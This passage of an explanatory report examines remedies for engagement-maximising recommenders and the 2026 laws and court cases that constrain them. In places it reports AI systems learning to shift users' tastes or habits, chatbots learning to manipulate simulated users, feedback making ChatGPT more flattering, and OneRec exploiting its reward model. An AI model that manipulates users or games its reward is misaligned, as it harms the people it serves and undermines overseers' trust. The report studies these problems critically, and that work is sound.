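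Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores each plan as though the person will stay put, so the short route is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short route.

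In the same way, a recommender trained like this could respond when an election made Ruth more interested in politics, but would gain nothing by creating that interest itself. In the simulated news service, this method reduced the drift in users' interests and lengthened training by less than 15 per cent. It did not slow the growth of users' loyalty to the service. Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty out of the delicate part because they considered it fair to earn loyalty with good recommendations. A company could abuse that choice by classifying a compulsive habit as loyalty.

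The method also has to estimate how Ruth's interests would have developed if the app had shown her something else, which is harder. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate beyond a single step, so researchers need a simulation or further assumptions.

A simpler version of the idea rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of each user's original tastes. According to *Discovering Agents*, whether this removes the incentive to change users' tastes depends on how engineers obtained the model. If they trained it on records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, its predictions may reflect how those recommendations changed people. The system could then learn to choose content that works by changing opinions, even though the model never changes.

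The easiest remedy to apply is a shorter horizon. A recommender rewarded only for the user's next response gets no reward for effects that appear weeks later, and it cannot plan to addict users gradually. But a shorter horizon may bring back clickbait, which was one reason platforms became interested in long-term rewards, and it would remove the restraint that planning ahead brought to Twitter's notifications. It would also give up some of the gains in return visits that Kuaishou reported for RLUR, though nobody has measured how much of those gains came from the longer horizon.

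Myopic training does not prevent influence either, as the chatbots trained on simulated users showed. The outer loop may still reward long-run effects, and context swapping did not reliably prevent this.

### Suggesting a break

Many platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) works out when a recommender designed to keep people using it should suggest a break unprompted. In its model, good recommendations make people return more often, but use reduces their interest, which recovers only when they rest. The equations come from ecology, where they describe predators that multiply until they run short of prey.

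Let α be the rate at which Ruth would drift away from the app without good recommendations, and β the pull of the recommendations. The app gets the most frequent use in the long run if the share of her requests that it answers by suggesting a break is

1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative

The app should suggest a break on 20 per cent of requests if α is 0.4 times β, and on none if α is more than half of β. It would therefore suggest breaks to the people on whom the recommendations have the strongest pull.

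In this model, if the app answered 20 per cent of Ruth's requests with a break, she would make about 4 per cent more requests but watch about 17 per cent fewer videos. A company that earns money from each video might reject this schedule even though it raises the number of requests, while a user worried about habit might dislike having more reasons to come back.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested a learned schedule of breaks on simulated users built from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. The schedule raised long-run use by 5.98 per cent over a feed without breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a threshold raised it by 5.74 per cent, but only with the best threshold, chosen with hindsight. A slightly lower threshold did more harm than good. The simulated users followed rules much like the ones behind the schedule, so real people might respond differently.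 The goal is still to increase use, and in the model the platform has to preserve well-being to achieve that.

Interruptions that aim to reduce use have had some success with real people. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which young adults saw their own face live on the screen for five seconds after every 20 short videos. This reduced overconsumption, although the image disappeared by itself and people were free to continue. Images captured beforehand worked less well because they seemed to appear unexpectedly. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and people might learn to ignore the interruption over weeks of use.

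The stronger evidence comes from limits that people set for themselves, as in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, where app use fell by 16 per cent. A platform that offered such a tool with the same guidance could lose roughly that much use, so companies have little reason to make their own limits effective.

### Rewarding something other than engagement

Another approach is to change the reward, because a system trained to raise engagement will do so by any means available. The most direct alternative to rewarding engagement is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues did this before re-sorting the tweets people were shown, and YouTube can do it with the survey responses among its candidate signals.

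Asking users whether they liked a reply probably helped to make ChatGPT more flattering. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking instead about *meta-preferences*, meaning what people want their future preferences and behaviour to be. Facebook might ask, "how much time would you want to spend next month on Facebook?" If Ruth answered 30 minutes a day, the platform could stop rewarding the system for any time she spent beyond that. It could also ask her afterwards whether she approves of how her use has changed.

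This would base the standard on users' own wishes, but it would still require judgement. Platforms have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on them, and it might be wrong to satisfy some wishes, such as a request for ever more extreme diets. Approval after the fact has the same weakness here as in Bob's case. Most people ignore surveys, so the company would also have to train a model to predict the missing answers, and the recommender could then learn to exploit that model's errors, as OneRec did with its reward model.

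Rewards can also depend on the content itself. In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score videos from 0 to 6 for how far they develop a topic. A funny or spectacular clip gets 0, an isolated opinion 1, an explanation of how something works 4, and a general principle that viewers could apply elsewhere 6. Five people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology scored a sample, and the researchers then used a language model to score about 150,000 videos.

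When the team tested 13 recommendation methods on this collection, the recommended videos were only marginally deeper than a random selection. Deng and colleagues conclude that recommenders favour shallow videos, but the low scores may mostly reflect the supply of videos, since a random selection was about as shallow. Engagement ranking might still be responsible if creators have learned from it what to make, but a test on one fixed collection cannot show whether they have.

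Depth would be a risky objective by itself. The criteria cover an argument's structure, not its accuracy, so an elaborate conspiracy theory could score well. The scoring used captions, categories and transcripts, so a silent film of a craftsman at work might get no credit. Wanting to laugh after a hard day is also a legitimate reason to open the app. The study evaluated existing methods on recorded data, so it does not estimate how much use a platform would lose by rewarding depth.

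Live tests suggest that less ambitious changes need not reduce use much. The alternative rankings that Stray, Baker and colleagues tested and Kuaishou's limit on content farms both had little effect on use, though they left most of the feed unchanged.

### What users can do themselves

People who dislike how a feed affects them can change their behaviour. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models someone who clicks less whenever their opinion drifts too far. When they click, their new opinion is an average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the one in the recommended item. Without a click, it moves back only towards the original.

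Suppose Ruth's original opinion is 0 and the app always recommends articles at 1. Each new opinion is an average that gives a weight of 0.5 to her original opinion, 0.3 to her current opinion and 0.2 to the article. If she clicks on everything, her opinion settles at about 0.29. If she instead halves her chance of clicking each time her opinion passes 0.15, she clicks less and less, and her opinion returns towards 0.

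The rule can only lower Ruth's chance of clicking, so once her opinion has drifted enough, she ignores nearly every recommendation, including those she would have enjoyed. It is better for her than clicking at a constant rate only if she cares enough about keeping her original opinion. Friends who keep clicking can still influence her through conversation. She also has to notice the drift and remember what she originally thought, which covert influence would make difficult. The platform in the model earns a reward for each click, so it does better with passive users.

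Users should lose less by correcting the feed with a button, like the one in Shirali's model, than by giving up clicking. They should also lose less by turning off personalisation, though some TikTok users enjoyed the app less without it. *SwitchTube* (2026), a proof of concept, describes "adaptable commitment interfaces", designs that help people keep to a decision about their own use but let them change it later.

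Controls that users must find and switch on will mostly help those who already know they have a problem, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people are partly unaware of their own problems. Users may also choose a setting once and forget it, while the company keeps improving the feed it was meant to limit. The default therefore matters more than the range of options.

### What outside researchers would need

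Most of the methods above depend on data that only the platforms have. To estimate how a feed changes its users' tastes, outside researchers would need to know everything each person saw, in order, including the items they ignored. A list of clicks is not enough, because choosing a gossip clip from a page of documentaries is stronger evidence that Ruth likes gossip than choosing it when there was nothing else.

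The records would also have to cover several recommendation policies, as the data used to train the model in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulation did. If everyone in the logs had the same policy, researchers could not separate its influence from changes that would have happened anyway. The company could record which version of the system made each recommendation and with what probability, and give a small share of users some random recommendations. YouTube and LinkedIn have collected partly random data of this kind, so this is practical. The records should start when people join, or researchers will mistake tastes that the feed has already shaped for original ones.

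Researchers could then check the method using platforms' own A/B tests. They would train a model of users on records from the old version of a feed, use it to predict what people would choose after several months with a new version, and compare the predictions with the choices of people randomly assigned to the new version. To check the tastes behind those choices as well, they would need to survey some of the same people, with their consent, about what they want to watch and whether they are happy with how their use has changed. The survey would also identify people who keep clicking on things they wish they didn't.

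Access to the model itself would also help researchers. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm, it did not release the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so outsiders could not test how it would treat a particular user. With the weights, or a secure service that runs the model for them, researchers could give the system two versions of Ruth's history that differ only in her politics and compare its recommendations. They would still need a record of changes to the system, since a platform can alter its feed during a study, as Meta did in 2020.

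Detailed viewing histories can reveal a person's health, religion or sexuality, so platforms have a legitimate reason to be cautious about sharing them, as well as a self-interested one. Researchers can do some studies without a platform's help. Meinhardt and colleagues built their own Android app to test interruptions to scrolling, and published it with the anonymised data and analysis scripts. Browser extensions like those used on X can record or re-order what volunteers see. But neither method lets researchers assign people to a different recommender inside the platform, or follow people who don't volunteer.

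Companies rarely grant that kind of access voluntarily. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a company that allows the research risks a damaging finding about itself. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a platform has manipulated anyone.

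## What do laws and courts now require of these systems?

Most of the rules that legislators and courts had produced by December 2026 cover what platforms disclose, which settings they offer users, how old users must be and how long teenagers can spend on the platform. A few address, in general terms, the reward that engineers choose for a recommender. None mentions how far into the future the system counts that reward, though a law could limit either the reward or this time span.

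### Europe's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to describe in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use, and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use *profiling*, meaning automated analysis of someone's personal data to predict their interests or behaviour. The TikTok users in Masciantonio and Gugushvili's experiment switched to this version.

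Neither article limits what the system maximises. A platform can truthfully tell Ruth that her feed depends mainly on what she has watched and liked, whether its system is myopic or plans weeks ahead. A feed without profiling can still aim at engagement, for example by showing everyone the videos that hold the average viewer longest. People also have to find the option. Ireland's regulator has pressed Meta on this point, according to Gadget Review's *Meta’s “Engagement-First” Dystopia*. Meta denies any breach and says it has added feeds without personalisation.

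Regulators can learn much more than users can. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must explain the design, logic and testing of its recommenders if asked by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission could therefore request the reward, the discount factor and the results of live tests. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for data that platforms don't publish, but this doesn't let them run experiments inside a platform.

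The Act's broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a very large platform to assess the *systemic risks* of its service every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. Those steps can include changing the recommender (Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt, *Just One More Video…*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). A risk assessment could in principle cover a long horizon or an outer loop that selects for habit, but the platform itself makes the first assessment.

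Article 28 also requires platforms to keep minors safe, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* The guidelines, which are not binding, advise against persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, such as endless scrolling. They also advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on what their behaviour suggests, which applies to the signals a system learns from.

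### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has used Articles 34 and 35 against both companies. Its first finding, in February 2026, concerned the design of TikTok's app, including the recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

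Kuaishou's engineers, by contrast, counted more frequent opening of the app as a success for RLUR. If the Commission is right to treat frequent opening as a warning sign, a company that trains a recommender to bring people back sooner is training it to increase the behaviour that should cause concern. The number of visits alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is correct.

The Commission went further in its July 2026 preliminary finding against Meta. It wants Facebook and Instagram to switch off autoplay and endless scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks, and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). This is the clearest demand in any of these cases that a company change what its system is trained to maximise. The law firm Slaughter and May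 objects in *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* that this demand challenges the main purpose of a recommender.

The phrase is open to interpretation. Meta could give less weight to minutes watched and more to return visits, which would arguably make the feed less engagement-oriented while making the system optimise over a longer period. Whether that helped users would depend on why they came back. A more exact order would have to specify which signals count and how far ahead the system may count them.

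On 6 November 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about rabbit holes. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more the "For You" feed recommends similar ones, and the Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding therefore covers how the system responds to its users over time, as well as the features around the feed. But a recommender that doesn't plan ahead would produce the same pattern, so the finding is not evidence that TikTok's system does. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram continues.

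None of these findings is final, and TikTok and Meta can still reply. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission fined X about 17 months after issuing preliminary findings against it. At the same pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on Meta's in December 2027, with appeals to follow.

The findings may not survive those appeals. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay, so Meta can argue that it could not have foreseen an order to switch autoplay off. A court would ask whether the law was clear at the time, regardless of the harm the design did. The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design under Article 35 first, as it did for minors under Article 28. Morgan suspects that the Commission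 wants a negotiated redesign more than a ruling. In that case the outcome would depend on what Meta offers, and companies find it easier to add a pause button than to change the reward their algorithms are trained to maximise.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

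These bans apply whatever the system's reward or horizon, because they concern techniques and effects. According to the Commission's guidelines on the article, a system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting the human feedback used to train it. This fits the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. An ordinary feed would be much harder to bring within the ban, because someone would have to show that it used a manipulative technique, compare users' decisions with those they would have made otherwise, and find significant harm. Small effects spread over millions of voters would be especially hard to prove.

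### Two proposals for new European rules

In autumn 2026, the Commission proposed two further laws. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to either.

The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account alone and let those aged 13 and 14 use a parent's account for an hour a day. It would ban profiling-based feeds that draw minors into rabbit holes of harmful content, and let minors adjust and reset their recommendations. It would also bar chatbots from simulating relationships in ways that make minors emotionally dependent (Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*). This rule would address the kind of attachment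 that Kirk and colleagues measured, but developers could still choose any reward that didn't lead to such dependence.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would cover adults too. It would let users turn off features such as autoplay, as well as notifications unrelated to their own activity on the service (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Breaking these rules would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not have to prove that a feature distorted anyone's choices (The National Law Review, *The Digital Fairness Act*). This would avoid the hardest step in applying the AI Act's ban, but only for features that legislators can list in advance.

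The proposal's rules on targeting are narrower. It would extend the DSA's ban on profiling minors for adverts to other websites and apps, along with the ban on using sensitive data such as health records. Its ban on harmful personalised prices would apply only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A retailer could therefore go on giving smaller coupons to loyal adults, as Baek and colleagues' system appears to have done. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising leaves it out, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

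### The Los Angeles verdict and the settlements

American law has changed mainly through the courts. For decades, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs in recent cases avoid this protection by focusing on how a company designed its product.

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for negligent design that contributed to a teenage girl's mental-health problems. It awarded $4.2 million against Meta, which is appealing, and $1.8 million against Google (DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*). At the trial, the companies were accused of building "addiction machines".

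The verdict covers the design as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much the recommenders contributed compared with autoplay or notifications, or whether a different reward would have prevented the harm to the girl. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such features can't be judged apart from the content. Their argument makes the legal line between features and content look artificial, since recommenders choose content. The damages don't require either company to change anything, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and a thousand verdicts of this size would cost $6 billion. That gives both companies a reason to reconsider any part of the design, including the reward.

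A second case did lead to specific changes. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. If the judge approves, teenagers would get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. They could also choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. An independent auditor would monitor compliance.

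Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* notes that the settlement does not require Meta to change the algorithm and that the engagement-ranked feed remains the default. But a daily cap limits the reward a recommender can get. If an app rewards its system for watch time and a 15-year-old reaches the two-hour limit most days, the system gets no more reward from her after that point each day. A system like RLUR, which is also rewarded when users return quickly, would lose less, because it would still be rewarded if she opened the app as soon as the curfew ended. The cap limits her daily use but does not remove the reward for getting her into the habit of returning.

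In *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (2026), Juvaria Shahid, a fellow at the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, rejects the popular comparison with the 1998 tobacco settlement, partly because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep evolving. This matters for any list of forbidden features that has to last ten years, because engineers and live tests will keep finding new ways to raise use within the rules.

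TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on similar terms. The state received $116.2 million and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Meta's deal has a comparable clause that adds $5 billion if its competitors make similar commitments. Keller (2026) criticises companies for paying state officials to impose rules on competitors in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. TikTok's concessions include "a default non-personalized feed for teen users", according to Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026). If teenagers start with that feed, the settlement goes further than Meta's, but the wording could mean only that they can set it as their default, as Meta's teenage users can.

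### State laws on addictive feeds, and free speech

New York and California have passed laws against showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's final rules take effect on 25 January 2027 (Mondaq's *Meta’s Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General*). Both laws define such a feed as one that uses information about the user or their device to select or rank user-generated posts. This definition covers both simple click predictors and RL systems that plan days ahead, but not a feed that shows everyone the same gripping videos. It is easy to apply because a regulator can check whether a feed uses personal data without knowing how engineers trained it.

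NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law on First Amendment free speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand but blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The judges reasoned that whether a personalised feed expresses a platform's own message depends on the facts of that feed. Individual companies could therefore still argue that the law violates their rights.

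What a feed's algorithm maximises bears on whether the feed legally counts as the platform's own speech. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true when algorithms respond only to how people behave online. A company that describes its feed as simply giving people what they want therefore weakens its claim that the feed is its own speech. Real feeds combine moderation under the platform's rules with ranking by predicted engagement.

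### Australia and China

Australia barred under-16s from having social media accounts in December 2025. A further plan, "my feed, my way", would require platforms to let everyone opt out of the algorithm and see mainly updates from friends, family and pages they follow. It would also make companies responsible for protecting under-18s from harmful content and fine them if they failed, The Straits Times reports. The plan doesn't restrict how platforms train the feed for users who don't opt out.

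China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also let people opt out and delete the labels a platform has attached to them. They go further by forbidding companies to set up algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment.

The Chinese ban applies directly to the model, so in principle it covers the reward and the horizon, but officials decide what counts as inducing addiction. In 2023, after the ban took effect, Kuaishou published its account of RLUR, which uses a reward for getting users to return quickly. This suggests the authorities don't treat such a reward as inducing addiction in itself. The standard fine, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), is trivial for a large platform, though officials can also suspend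 a service's updates.

| Rule or case | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach the reward or the horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | In force | No, only disclosure and an alternative feed |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta | Possibly the reward, if Meta has to make its feed "less engagement-oriented" |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Only if the system manipulates people and causes significant harm |
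| KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Partly for minors' feeds, otherwise age limits and switches |
| Los Angeles verdict | Meta is appealing | Only through the threat of damages |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Agreed in August, subject to court approval | No, but time limits reduce what the system can earn |
| New York and California laws | New York's takes effect in January 2027; an appeals court let California's feed restrictions stand | No, they depend on the data a feed uses |
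| Australia's "my feed, my way" | Planned | No |
| China's recommendation rules | In force | In principle, through a ban on models that induce addiction |

### User choice and weak evidence

TikTok calls the Commission's February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". It responded to the November findings by saying that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (quoted in Dittmer (2026), *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). Meta also disagrees with the findings against it and points to its Teen Accounts, which have extra protections (Moon (2026), *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*).

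This defence depends on whether the controls work. TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user presses "Not interested" under one, according to Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. In Shirali's model, such a button makes a feed easier to steer, but only because the algorithm takes account of it. A regulator could test whether the button works by pressing it on half of a set of matched accounts and comparing how many similar videos each half then receives.

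The Commission's Digital Fairness Act also leaves the choice to users. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects that it leaves the off switch hidden in the settings of apps whose design undermines personal choice. Her group wants non-personalised recommendations by default (The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*).

The companies have a stronger argument when they dispute the causal evidence, because the average effects on mood were small and no experiment isolated the recommender's effect. How much this helps them depends on the legal test. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the product contributed to one person's harm. Under Article 34, a platform must assess "actual or foreseeable" harm across all its users, so the Commission doesn't have to show that a particular teenager became depressed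 because of TikTok.

In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose making the test concrete by looking for attention capture together with damage to autonomy, mental health or social participation. They would measure attention capture by time spent, loss of control over that time and exposure to intense content. This avoids having to prove clinical addiction, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment showed that loss of control can be measured. Autonomy is the weak point, because a regulator would still need to say what a person would have chosen without the system.

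### Consent from someone the system has shaped

Opt-outs and consent forms assume that people arrive at a platform with wishes of their own and can judge whether it serves them. In *Beyond possessive agency* (2025), Will Mbioh, a law lecturer at the University of Kent, argues that European and British law rests on this assumption throughout. The law treats agency as something each user possesses, and the platform as a separate tool. But a recommender that uses bandit methods or RL learns from each response and then influences the next one. By the time a user decides whether to keep a personalised feed, the feed has helped to form the tastes that guide the decision. Travis Greene's thesis, *Persons and AI-driven Personalization* (2023), makes a related argument, describing personalisation as the "goal-directed control" of people and listing behaviour modification without consent among the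 features of RL-based systems.

Mbioh also claims that the gap between what these systems predict and what users do is now negligible. That goes beyond the evidence. Accurate prediction doesn't imply control, since a system could predict Ruth's clicks perfectly by knowing her well, without influencing her. The argument about consent requires only that past recommendations have some influence on present choices, as the celebrity clips in China seem to have had.

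If the argument is right, even a well-designed opt-out protects people less the longer they use a platform. Offering the choice when someone joins would help, because the system has not yet influenced them, but they would also know less about what they were choosing. Parental consent avoids the problem that the system may have changed what a child wants, but it relies on a parent who may never see the feed.

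Other rules don't depend on the user's consent, such as curfews, the AI Act's ban and the duty to reduce systemic risks. The KIDS Act would add another by making very large platforms prove that their services are safe for minors and submit a compliance plan to an independent auditor. An auditor could ask for evidence that only the company can produce, such as a live test that compares short and long optimisation horizons and measures outcomes such as teenagers' sleep and self-control. The proposal does not specify such a test, so its value would depend on what the Commission and its auditors accept as proof.
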